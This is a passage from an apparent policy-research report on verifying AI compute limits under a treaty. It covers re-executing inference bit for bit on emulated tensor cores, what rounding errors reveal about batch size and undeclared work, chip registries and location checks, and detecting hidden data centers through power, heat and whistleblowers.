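Badash and colleagues used their test results to write a program that imitates tensor cores on an ordinary processor. It covers Ampere, Hopper and Lovelace (the L40S's generation) and handles 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. In 100,000 multiplications of random 16 × 16 matrices, every result matched the GPU's bit for bit.

The paper reports that a sum whose exact value is about 0.002 came out as 0 on an L40S and as 0.0020 on an A100. This is hard to explain because the researchers later found the same structure in both chip generations, which should give the same answer on both. The random tests suggest that the program represents tensor cores correctly, so the difference may come from something else in how the two chips ran the example.

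The program is slow. On an Apple M4 Pro processor, it took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, a rate of about 3 billion operations per second. One of the example site's chips, running at its peak speed, could do the same multiplication in about a seventh of a millisecond.

Cankaya estimates that about 30 server processors could re-run 3,200 requests a day, assuming that imitation slows them tenfold. Each would have to imitate about 1.5 trillion operations per second, some 500 times the rate measured on the Apple processor. A large server processor has many more cores, and Badash and colleagues had not optimized their code, but the measurement still suggests that the slowdown could be much more than tenfold.

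The program also covers only matrix multiplication. To reproduce a complete model, a verifier has to imitate the model's other operations and know which kernels combined the blocks.

### What changes the result, and what doesn't

Cankaya studied complete models and first measured how much their results vary. Cankaya ran unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, another common program for running models, on Nvidia GPUs rented from two cloud services. Cankaya used no settings that force repeatable results. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long, and the set-ups being compared all received the same text.

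Repeated runs on the same set-up gave bit-identical results, except in the few kernels that use atomic additions. One test ran the same prompt through a 7-billion-parameter model ten times on each of seven GPU products. Each product gave identical results all ten times. Two versions of the A100, on cards from different cloud services, matched each other. Two versions of the H100 matched each other and the newer H200, which has more memory but the same tensor cores. The A40 and the L40S each gave distinct results.

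Cankaya interprets these groups as generations of tensor cores. That is only roughly true. The A40 and A100 both belong to the Ampere generation, but the A40's results differed from the A100's almost as much as from the H100's. The signature seems to depend on the specific chip design within a generation and on the kernels that Nvidia's software selects for it.

Software updates can affect rounding errors as much as the chip does. On A100s, updating CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing, but between versions 11.8 and 12.1, the model's hidden states (the internal results that pass from layer to layer) differed by 1–5%. Cankaya attributes the difference to changes in how Nvidia's matrix library chooses kernels.

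Batch size did not affect the result when the model processed prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, because the software used the same kernels for all batch sizes. When the model generated answers, changing the batch size usually changed the result. Some neighbouring sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave identical results, but less often as the text grew longer.

A verifier with the wrong type of chip would miss many of these differences. Cankaya tested this by repeating A100 work on H100s and, in one case, also repeating H100 work on A100s. The table compares the effect of a false declaration with the ordinary difference between the two chips. A ratio near 1 means the verifier cannot detect the false declaration.

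| What the operator misreports | Ratio when reading a prompt | Ratio when writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Method of 4-bit compression | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Method of calculating attention | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Kernel for the same compressed weights | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Number of chips sharing each layer | 0.90 | Not tested |

A tolerance wide enough to allow for a different type of chip would therefore also let an operator misreport its batch size. To check batch size from rounding errors, the verifier needs the same type of chip or an exact imitation of it.

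### The five facts a verifier needs

According to Cankaya, a verifier can reproduce every bit of an inference result if the operator avoids floating-point atomic additions and records five things:

1. the type of chip
2. the exact weights, in the number format the chips used
3. how the operator split the model across chips, both for reading prompts and for writing answers
4. the versions of all the software, and any custom kernels
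5. the batch size at every pass through the model

The first four rarely change while a service is running. The fifth changes constantly, but recording it takes only one whole number per pass. If a server reads prompts and writes answers in the same pass, it must also record each request's length and whether it was reading or writing for that request.

To use these facts without trusting an Nvidia chip, Cankaya built an emulator that runs entirely on ordinary processors. It imitates tensor cores much as the program by Badash and colleagues does, but draws on other researchers' measurements. Both programs model the A100 as adding products in groups of eight, with the same limit on how small a number can be and still affect the sum. This match provides some independent support for the most basic part of the emulator.

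GPUs calculate exponentials and square roots with fast approximations that depend on built-in tables, so Cankaya recorded the chip's output for every possible input. The outputs for exponentials fill a 4-gigabyte file. The emulator also combines blocks in the same order as each kernel. Nvidia doesn't document which kernel its standard matrix library uses for each matrix shape, so Cankaya catalogued them.

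The tests used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. In the attention part of a layer, the emulator reproduced all 71 million intermediate values for a text of 4,000 tokens on an A100. It also exactly reproduced the layer's other main part, the feed-forward block, on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. Most of these tests covered one block at a time, but the emulator also matched the complete 36-layer model for texts of 32 and 250 tokens on an A100.

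The tests also show that verification can fail if the verifier assumes the wrong kernels. For a 256-token text on an L40, 42% of the feed-forward block's output values from an emulator set up for a different Nvidia library differed from the real model's. Most of the mismatched values were off by only one or two units in the last digit, but that is enough to fail a hash check.

### Where exact reproduction still fails

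On the H100, Nvidia's library sometimes uses kernels from the proprietary nvjet family, which the emulator doesn't yet cover. For a 100-token text, this caused mismatches in 37.9% of the values in one step. Cankaya describes the problem as rare and says it disappears above about 250 tokens. However, the reported tests process a whole text in one pass. When a model writes an answer, each pass handles only one token per request, so the matrices have the same shapes as those for a short text. The problem could therefore be more common when models write answers than it was in these tests.

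The emulator also covers only dense models, while most leading models are mixtures of experts, which use different parts of their weights for different tokens. Cankaya read the code of one such model and found no operation that the emulator couldn't imitate. In repeated runs on real GPUs, all but one of the mixture-of-experts models gave identical results, and the exception used a kernel with atomic additions. These are good reasons to expect that the emulator can be extended to mixtures of experts, but nobody has yet shown that it can.

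All the experiments used Nvidia hardware. Other researchers have measured the arithmetic of AMD's chips in similar ways, so an emulator for those chips looks feasible. A state that designs its own AI chips would have to let the verifier test them.

Training is still the most important gap for the example rule. The emulator doesn't cover the backward pass, which computes how to adjust a model's weights. On H100s, FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for calculating attention, can use atomic additions in that pass. Even with its repeatable mode switched on, the verifier would have to emulate the extra kernels and the way thousands of chips combine their updates.

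Cankaya, who is also the paper's only author, presented it at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, where it won a Best Paper award. The code is public, so others can check the results, but a government would want several teams to reproduce them on many more chips and software versions before accusing anyone on this basis.

### Telling one type of chip from another

Verifiers can also infer the chip from the result. Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) showed this with ordinary processors in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*. They ran three small image-recognition models on nine machines, six of them in the cloud, and grouped the machines whose outputs were identical. The simplest model separated the machines into four groups and the two more complex ones into six. Machines of the same processor generation usually fell into the same group, but two that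 were nominally of the same generation fell into different groups.

Much of the signature came from software, which plans a model's calculations to suit the processor before running them. When Schlögl and colleagues ran one plan on three different machines, the results were identical, but plans made on different machines gave different results even when a single machine ran them all. The outputs therefore identified the processor the plan was made for, not necessarily the one that ran it. Substituting one processor for another without changing the outputs should be harder on GPUs, because the tensor cores themselves differ in how they add numbers.

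They also created images that lie almost exactly between two categories, so that a tiny rounding difference changes the label. An investigator using such an image needs to see only the label, not the model's numerical scores. The method worked for 48% of the images made for the simplest model but only 3% of those made for the most complex.

Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) applied both ideas to GPUs in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*. They trained a classifier on the digits of models' output scores. With full access to the model, they could tell GPU types apart with 83.9–100% accuracy. Without that access, accuracy was at best three times that of random guessing. A treaty verifier would normally have full access, because it can load the declared weights on its trusted cluster.

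Even with full access, the method could not distinguish two older chips, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti, because they have the same kind of processor and round in the same way. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Clifford and colleagues that uses hardware differences to lock a model so that it works only on certain chips.

Rounding thus identifies a type of chip, and sometimes only a family of similar products, but it can't identify an individual chip. Two A100s of the same version in different data centers produce the same bits, even if the factory switched off different faulty parts in each, because they have the same number of working parts and the same tensor cores. If the example site's 10,000 chips are all of one model, their results would look the same as those from a hidden chip of that model elsewhere.

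## What rounding evidence can show about undeclared use

Rounding errors are evidence about work the operator has declared. They can help the verifier decide how much chip time to credit to a declaration, but they don't measure how much the site computed in total.

Checking that the declared computation ran matters because people using other methods often assume that it did. Kimpson and colleagues, for instance, made this assumption when they calculated how much undeclared work could go undetected in a power reading. They leave proving it to re-execution and similar checks.

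### From a matching result to chip-hours

In principle, a verifier could get from a matching hash to an estimate of chip time in five steps:

1. The operator commits to an output and to a hash of an internal result, and network taps make later changes detectable.
2. The verifier repeats the calculation under the declared conditions and gets the same hash.
3. The match supports the declared type of chip, software and batch size.
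4. Together with the size of the model, these details determine how many operations the calculation took.
5. The verifier works out how long that should take, adds up the times for all declared work, and compares the total with the chip-hours available.

Cankaya's experiments support steps 2 and 3 for inference. Step 1 depends on a tap design that engineers have yet to validate. Steps 4 and 5 are a deduction, and no published study appears to have tested all the steps together. The resource accounting in Cankaya's system overview would follow similar steps but is still a proposal.

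Suppose a server with eight of the example site's chips runs a model of 200 billion parameters and answers 32 requests at once. Each pass through the model adds one token to every answer and takes 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 32 ≈ 1.3 × 10^13 operations. If the verifier times this pass on an identical server and gets 20 milliseconds, the MFU is 8%. At 50 passes per second, the server should produce 1,600 tokens per second. If its recorded average is only 1,200, a quarter of its time is unexplained. This calculation doesn't rely on an assumed MFU, the main source of error in the accounts.

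Step 4 can fail because the chip may have done less arithmetic than the declared text seems to need. Servers often store the intermediate results for earlier turns of a conversation to avoid recalculating them. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) replayed chat conversations in which about 64% of the prompt tokens repeated the previous turn. If that were true of the average OpenRouter request, the server would process about 2,500 tokens instead of 6,000. An operator that declared all 6,000 would get credit for more than twice the work it did. Rounding might expose this, because the point where the stored text ends can change how the chip groups its additions.

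A dishonest operator could also look for a model that seems to need a lot of compute but runs on little. Kimpson and colleagues cite work by Gong and colleagues (2026) in which a "hollow" model passes zero-knowledge proofs of inference while using little compute. Re-execution may have the same weakness.

Step 5 can fail because two programs can produce the same bits at different speeds. In one mixture-of-experts model, Xin and colleagues found that 18 kernel settings, which engineers had tuned for speed at different batch sizes, all gave the same bits as a single fixed setting. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, describes a pair of kernels designed to add in the same order. An operator with an undisclosed faster kernel of this kind would pass every check and have chip time left over, so the verifier would have to time the fastest program it knows of that gives the declared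 result.

### When eight extra inputs leave a trace

Suppose the server declares batches of 32 requests but actually processes 40. The eight undeclared requests make up a fifth of its work.

Suppose an operator declares a batch of 32 requests but runs eight more alongside them. The extra requests add little time while the model is writing answers, because each pass spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory, whether it serves 32 requests or 40. The chip-hour accounts could easily miss the extra work, but rounding may reveal it. With 40 requests, the software may choose a different kernel or split the sums into a different number of parts, and the internal results for the declared answers then differ in their last digits from a re-run with 32. If the verifier tries other batch sizes and finds that 40 matches exactly, it has good evidence of eight undeclared inputs.

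The extra inputs leave no trace if the software handles both batch sizes the same way. For mixture-of-experts models, the software may look up its settings in a table and use the row nearest to the number of tokens in the batch. If the table had rows for 32 and 64, a batch of 40 would use the row for 32. Different settings also sometimes produce the same rounding, as the 18 settings did. In another case, Xin and colleagues found that two settings gave different values for 31 of 32 token probabilities. They conclude that such cases can be told apart only by measuring, not by reading the code.

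Neighbouring batch sizes sometimes produce the same rounding too, but Cankaya's comparison across chip types covered only nine sizes between 1 and 17, so distinguishing 32 from 40 would need a separate test. An operator could run such tests in advance to learn how many inputs it can add unnoticed. The verifier can run the same tests and assume the largest batch that would give the same result. If every size from 32 to 40 produced the same rounding, the verifier would treat a declared 32 as a possible 40.

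The result is different when the model reads prompts, because it processes the tokens of all the prompts together. With prompts of 6,000 tokens, 32 requests make a matrix of 192,000 rows and 40 make one of 240,000. Both are large enough that the software should use the same kernel, as it did in Cankaya's tests on prompts above about 4,000 tokens. Adding eight prompts of this length would therefore leave no rounding trace.

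The gap in detecting extra prompts is large, since prompts make up nine-tenths of the tokens in OpenRouter's traffic. Timing can partly fill it. Arithmetic speed usually limits how fast a model can process prompts, so 25% more prompts should take roughly 25% longer. The verifier would rely mainly on timing to find extra prompts and on rounding to find extra answers.

To use rounding this way, the verifier has to regenerate the answer one token at a time, as the operator did. Running the model once over the finished answer is faster, but Cankaya tried this on A100s, the same type of chip used to generate the answers, and could not tell a wrong batch size from the right one.

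### What the extra inputs were

Even a clear mismatch would not show what the eight inputs contained. In Cankaya's experiments, the words in the rest of the batch never affected the declared result, so a secret military query and a line of random text would leave the same trace.

That doesn't hold for every server. Some servers save time by converting the numbers passing through the model to 8 bits, which requires dividing them by a scale. If the software uses one scale for the whole batch, an unusually large number from one input changes the rounding of all the others. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantamination* that one 8-bit mode of vLLM uses a single scale by default. They worked out the tokens of another input in the batch from the changes in their own output, with 99.6–100% accuracy.

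A verifier would find this much harder. The experiments used batches of two, and Foerster and colleagues expect more noise in larger batches. To repeat any one request, the verifier would also need the text of every other request in its batch. An operator hiding undeclared use could remove the effect by using a separate scale for each token, as many servers already do.

The hidden inputs in this example are also a limited concern under the example rule. They pass through the declared model's weights, so they can't train a different model, although their answers could be used to train one. If half the example site served customers at 10% MFU, the declared requests would take 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP over the 90 days. The hidden inputs would add a quarter to that, or about 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the threshold.

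An operator could free far more chip time by understating the batch size of its declared requests. Suppose it processes 32 requests together but reports four batches of eight. If a pass takes about as long with eight requests as with 32, the operator gets credit for four times the chip time it used. Across half the example site, that would free 8.1 million chip-hours, enough for a secret training run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% MFU. The operator could say it uses small batches because its customers pay for quick replies. Rounding would be direct evidence against the reported batch size, as long as batches of eight and 32 round differently.

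### When batch size stops mattering

Batch-invariant kernels, whose results don't depend on the rest of the batch, remove the rounding evidence of batch size, as Cankaya acknowledges. With these kernels, the verifier can re-run a request alone, and the operator doesn't need to record the batch size. But an operator who processed 40 requests instead of the declared 32, or reported one batch of 32 as four batches of eight, would pass every re-run.

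Until recently, batch-invariant kernels were too slow for most services. *LLM-42* (January 2026) reports that throughput fell by 56% when a single request needed repeatable results, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. It suggests this may be why companies used these kernels mainly for debugging and verification.

The slowdown from repeatable computation has since fallen sharply, at DeepSeek and elsewhere. Xin and colleagues kept the fast kernels and held only the choice among them constant. Once tuned for each workload, their system took 4–17% longer per token than standard settings, while the repeatable modes built into two popular serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as standard.

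Developers also have their own reasons to switch to batch-invariant software. When Xin and colleagues changed only how busy a server was, its answers changed on 33 of 1,319 mathematics problems. Such changes make evaluations hard to repeat. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, and small differences between the generating and training software can ruin the run. In their test, a run with standard settings collapsed, while one with batch-invariant software stayed stable. A treaty verifier therefore can't count on operators to keep using kernels that reveal the batch size.

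Padding is another way to make results repeatable. The server always runs batches of the same shape and fills empty places with dummy inputs. *CoRun* (2026) uses this approach, and *BlockLock* (2026) reports that a similar method added only 5.4–6.9% to running time, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled it. The rounding would reflect the full shape of the batch, including the dummy inputs. An operator could declare 32 requests and eight dummies, then put secret requests in the eight places. Since the contents of those places don't affect the declared results, the verifier could not tell the secret requests from dummies. It would have to treat every padded place as possible undeclared work.

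Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require operators to use kernels whose results depend on whatever the verifier needs to check, such as batch size. The paper mentions this idea in one sentence and doesn't test it. Ordinary kernels would not be enough, because they round the same way at some different batch sizes, and their rounding usually doesn't depend on batch size for long prompts. Engineers would have to design kernels that give a distinct result for every batch size, and operators would lose the repeatability that makes batch-invariant software attractive.

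Such a rule might not stop a determined cheat either. Xin and colleagues show that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the batch affects the result only through the software's choice of kernel. They make results repeatable by fixing that choice. A dishonest operator could presumably use the same technique to fix the kernel that standard software chooses for 32 requests, and then process 40. A kernel designed to reveal batch size would be harder to get around, but each request's sums are separate from the others', so an operator could write a replacement that adds numbers in the order used for 32 requests while processing 40. Nobody has published a test of this attack or measured how much it would slow the server. If it works without slowing the server much, a matching result would show how the chip added the numbers, but not how many requests it processed.

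### Work that leaves no trace

Some undeclared work never affects a declared result, however the kernels behave:

- **Separate jobs between declared ones.** A chip can finish a declared pass, run part of a secret training job, and return to declared work. The secret job does its own sums, so every declared output still matches. The server that produced 1,200 tokens per second instead of 1,600 could have spent the missing quarter of its time this way. If the whole example site did the same, it would have time for 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 50% MFU, just under the threshold.
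- **Chips that submit no outputs.** The verifier has nothing to repeat. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that small numerical differences can identify the system behind a chatbot from its text alone, but somebody has to be able to question the chatbot.
- **Hidden sites.** Chips at an unknown location produce no records for the verifier to sample.

To find separate jobs on known chips, the verifier needs accurate timing or physical measurements, such as the supply-current monitor that Kimpson tested.

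A match also doesn't show when the calculation ran or which chip performed it. An operator could run the declared work on hidden chips of the same type and use the known ones for something else. Cankaya proposes that the verifier send unpredictable numbers while the work is running, and that the operator immediately combine them with the model's internal results, so that the record could not be prepared in advance or produced later. The verifier would still need to know which machine had replied, perhaps by using taps close to each server.

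### What a test on training would have to measure

The example rule concerns training, but Cankaya's experiments cover only inference. In tests by Xin and colleagues, training software recalculated the probabilities a model had given to its own generated answers, and every one matched bit for bit. This confirms the forward pass, which training shares with inference, but not the backward pass or the exchange of updates among thousands of chips, where atomic additions can make results vary. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training without that variation, but for debugging rather than for detecting violations.

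For a convincing test, one team would have to hide known amounts of work in a declared training run while another tried to find it. The first team could run a secret job while the declared one was waiting for data, put extra sequences into a batch but leave them out of the weight update, or use a faster kernel that gives the same bits. The researchers would need to report four results:

- how often honest training segments fail to match when the verifier repeats them, including after hardware faults and software updates
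- how much hidden work of each kind the verifier finds, and the smallest amount it can reliably detect
- how much each method of hiding slows the secret job and the declared one
- how accurately the verifier can predict the running time of declared work from the details it has confirmed

The five-step chain's usefulness for the accounts would depend largely on how accurate the time estimates are. At 50% MFU, a hidden run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, would take about 2.8 million of the example site's 21.6 million chip-hours. If the declared runs supposedly use all of the site's chip-hours, the verifier has to predict their total running time to within about 13% to notice the discrepancy.

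## Finding undeclared chips and data centers

A state can train a secret model on chips the verifier doesn't know about and report truthfully on everything else. Meters, taps, re-runs and compute accounts all start from a list of sites and chips, so the example site would pass every one of these checks. The verifier therefore has to test whether the list is complete. It can use records of chip production and sales, signals from the chips, traces of buildings and electricity use, and people who know what the state is doing.

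### How many missing chips would matter

A run at the threshold needs about 3,200 chips of the kind used at the example site, running for 90 days at 40% MFU. If the state could wait a year, it would need about 800.

Smugglers have moved many times that number. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report from the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China in violation of US export controls by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. A report from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000.

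Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, which implies a world total of about 20 million. The table converts these figures into hidden runs, counting each smuggled chip in the CNAS estimate as one H100.

| Group of chips | Estimated size | Runs of 10^25 FLOP possible in 90 days |
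|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China in 2024, CNAS low estimate | 10,000 | 3 |
| Smuggled into China in 2024, CNAS median | 140,000 | 44 |
| Smuggled into China through 2025, Epoch AI median | 660,000 | 205 |
| All AI chips in China, implied by Epoch AI's figures | 2 million | 620 |
| All AI chips in the world, implied by Epoch AI's figures | 20 million | 6,200 |

The verifier could rule out a single hidden run at the threshold only if its list of China's chips were more than 99.8% complete. A Chinese verifier would need an even more complete list of American chips, since five US companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute. But it would have to deal with only a few large owners.

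Outside estimates can't provide that precision. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high smuggling figures is 1.3 million H100 equivalents, about 400 times what the hidden run needs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls its title question unanswered and tries two methods. One counts every chip China could have procured, and the other infers the total from what Chinese models need for training and serving customers. Such estimates are still useful for catching large omissions. If China declared one million H100 equivalents and several independent estimates were near two million, the verifier would have good grounds to ask about the rest.

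### Counting chips from the factory onward

A chip registry records every AI chip, its owner and its location. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on tracking chips and checking their use to verify its FLOP limits. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, would build the system in stages, first giving each state-of-the-art chip a unique ID and then adding a chain of custody, which records each time a chip changes hands.

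The count has to start in the factory, where small errors matter. Suppose a factory makes 1.25 million chips a year, of which 80% work. If it secretly kept 3,200 working chips and reported them as defective, the working share it reported would fall from 80% to 79.7%, which wouldn't look suspicious. Inspectors would also have to count the rejects and watch the factory destroy them. They could also compare the chip count with deliveries of the fast memory that AI chips need, which often comes from another company.

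After the sale, inspectors can check the registry by sampling. Suppose a state has registered 2 million chips and moved 3,200 of them to a hidden site. If inspectors pick 1,430 registered chips at random and ask to see them, they have about a 90% chance of picking at least one that is missing. Each chip needs an ID that is hard to copy, such as a signature from a key inside it, or the state could show the inspectors a different chip with a forged serial number. The inspections also have to come at short notice, before the state can bring the missing chips back.

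Some chips will be missing for innocent reasons. If data centers scrap 1% of 2 million chips a year, that is 20,000 chips, six times as many as the hidden run needs. The registry would therefore need proof of disposal too.

Sampling the registry can't reveal a chip that nobody entered, which is a particular problem for older stock. Companies sold millions of AI chips before any registry existed, and some buyers resold them, so the manufacturer's records may end with a middleman. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes a November 2025 case in which US prosecutors accused three people of sending chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer,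 helped provide restricted chips to China. If such allegations are true, the manufacturer's customer list shows who bought the chips but not who is using them.

Data center operators can supply part of a chip's history. In an overview on Mondaq, a law firm warns that US export controls apply to the chips themselves, so a company that only houses a customer's servers may be liable if they contain restricted chips. The firm advises operators to find out which chips they host and who owns and uses them. A verifier could compare those records with the manufacturer's sales, at least in countries where the state under inspection can't order the operator to change them.

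Domestic production is harder to check because the state may control both the factory and its records. The United States and its allies can compare Nvidia's reported sales with TSMC's output, but they would need a treaty to get similar access to a Chinese factory making chips for a Chinese company. Inspectors could then count what the known factories make, but they would still miss a secret production line. Harack and colleagues' estimate, based on the money and skilled people available, could put an upper bound on the size of such a line, but it would not be precise enough to rule out a few thousand chips.

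### The registry in Plan A

The most detailed recent proposal for a registry is part of a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released in July 2026. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario "Plan A" and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The group's earlier post, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, also listed chip tracking and an international registry among the means of verification.

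Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text but is not a listed co-author, explains how the two governments would bring the chips under control:

1. They order the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and both send auditors to check.
2. They trace existing chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.
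3. They move the chips they find to licensed data centers called "whitesites", which the other side's auditors can inspect.
4. Auditors at the factories check that all new chips go to whitesites too.

Under the rules described in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centers would be legally required to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. The blogger compares this with US rules on addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register. He thinks chips would be easier to regulate because there are fewer factories and larger companies own them.

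The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips. That is not enough for the example rule. If China has the equivalent of 2 million H100s, the missing 1.5% is equivalent to 30,000 H100s, which could complete nine runs at the threshold in 90 days. By the late 2020s, when the scenario's agreement begins, China's total would probably be much larger.

Plan A can tolerate this because it has a different aim. According to the blog, it estimates that a secret project with so little compute would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage. A verifier that has to enforce a fixed FLOP limit can't use that argument, because a run can break the limit without threatening anyone's lead.

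The 98.5% estimate is also for a scenario in which both governments cooperate with the search. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this scenario assumes the political change the whole policy depends on. He notes that individual authors give Plan A only a 3–15% chance of happening, and that by their own analysis the agreement has about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years.

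### Checking where a chip is

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to confirm a chip's location. Inspectors can visit, which requires access but no new technology, or the chip can prove its location remotely.

For a remote check, a server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, so

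distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A reply after one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. Light travels about a third slower in glass fiber, which would cut the limit to 100 kilometers, but a careful verifier would use the higher figure in case the operator has a faster radio link. An operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but it can't make a distant chip seem closer unless it has copied the key to a machine near the server. Measurements from several servers narrow down where the chip could be.

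Real networks add detours and waiting time. Work led by Kohls in 2022 achieved a median error of under 100 kilometers, which is usually enough to tell whether a chip has left the country but much less useful for finding a secret site inside it. If the operator moved 3,200 chips from the example site to a warehouse 20 kilometers away, the measured location might hardly change. The verifier could put a server inside the declared site and require a reply within a tenth of a millisecond, which would place the chip within 15 kilometers. But the chip also needs time to calculate its signature, and for every extra tenth of a millisecond the verifier allows, the chip could be another 15 kilometers away.

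The US Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported chips. Its committee approval in March 2026 added to China's suspicion of American chips. In early December the Act was close to becoming law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include it in the final version of the annual defense bill. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, as it has every year for half a century.

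The Act would not necessarily require location signals from the chips, because the draft also allowed inspections or statements by companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could track the chips, but they never put this in writing and the company did not confirm his account. Eastland reports that Nvidia has since said it will require its "neocloud" customers (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use software that can track chip locations for US government audits.

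*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House committee passed in March. That version gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and allowed "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that this wording doesn't require surprise visits, so the inspected party could move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrive. This seems right for predictable visits, although the department could choose to inspect at random times.

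As a treaty tool, the Act would also be one-sided. It covers chips that leave the United States or move within a foreign country, so it would give China no information about American data centers and the United States none about chips that China makes for itself. Where chips do report their location, the signals would show only where they are. All 10,000 chips at the example site could report from the right building throughout the 90 days while a third of them trained a secret model.

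### Looking for buildings, heat and power

A chip without a registry entry or a tracking signal still needs electricity and cooling. The largest AI data centers use as much power as a city and would be hard to hide from satellite imagery. Under the example rule, the hidden site could be much smaller, which makes it harder to find. At the example site's rate of 10 megawatts for 10,000 chips, 3,200 chips would draw about 3.2 megawatts, roughly as much as 2,700 average American homes, and would fit in an ordinary industrial building.

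Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which an infrared camera may be able to detect. Spread evenly over a hectare, the heat would come to 320 watts per square meter, about a third of strong midday sunlight, so it should be easier to see at night. But bakeries, foundries and ordinary data centers also give off heat. An operator could also release the heat into a river or put the chips inside a factory that was already hot.

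Grid records have similar problems. A new 3.2-megawatt connection normally leaves paperwork at the utility, and orders for transformers and cooling equipment leave records with suppliers. But a state that owns the utility can falsify its records, or it could avoid a new connection by diverting about 1% of the power from an aluminum smelter that draws 300 megawatts. Foreign suppliers' records are more reliable because the state has less control over them.

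Large systems are easy to miss even when their owners aren't hiding them from inspectors. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiles a dataset of more than 500 systems from public information and estimates that it covers only 10–20% of all those that exist. It counts any system that, when it started operating, had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. Governments should be able to find more because they also have spy satellites and intercepted messages, though a state cheating on a treaty would also take more care to hide its systems.

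Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements to verification because these sources are less robust than other methods. An image of an unexplained substation beside a windowless building can justify an inspection. A lack of such images is weak evidence that no hidden site exists, especially one of this size.

### People who would know

A secret site also needs people to buy the chips, install them, keep them running and train the model. Three of Baker and colleagues' six main layers of verification are ways of learning from people: whistleblower programs, interviews, and national intelligence. All three can reveal violations at both known and hidden sites. They also need little or no new technology, so they could be ready sooner than meters or taps.

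Baker and colleagues say that the effectiveness of whistleblower programs depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. The formula for sampling false records can show how much the number matters. If everyone who knows about the hidden site independently has the same chance of telling the verifier, it gives these probabilities that at least one person does:

| People who know | Each has a 2% chance of reporting | Each has a 0.2% chance of reporting |
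|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 4% |
| 100 | 87% | 18% |
| 500 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

These chances are invented, and the people would not act independently. A government would choose those it trusted most, watch them, and perhaps punish their families if they talked. It could also tell most of them a cover story, so that an electrician, for example, would think the building was a bank's data center and see nothing to report.

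Rewards could make people more likely to come forward. In 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10–30% of the resulting fines. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, it would also require an investigation of credible reports within 60 days and bar employers from retaliating. The House had not yet voted on it. Such a law can protect a salesperson who exposes a smuggler, but it offers much less to an engineer at a secret government site, who would probably need a safe way to contact the verifier and a way out of the country. Baker and colleagues want any whistleblowing program to be non-public and narrow in scope, so that staff can report violations without revealing other secrets.

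Inspectors can interview people separately and look for contradictions. If the example site's staff list includes 40 training specialists but nobody can say what ten of them did for three months, that may be a reason to search elsewhere. Staff could still agree on a story beforehand. Baker and colleagues think better lie detection might help but warn that governments could abuse it.

An intelligence agency can search without the state's permission, by recruiting agents, intercepting messages or breaking into computers. But other countries will find the results hard to check, and the agency may be unwilling to reveal how it got them. A tip would therefore be more useful if the treaty let the verifier demand an inspection without disclosing where the tip came from.

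### Spreading the run over small sites

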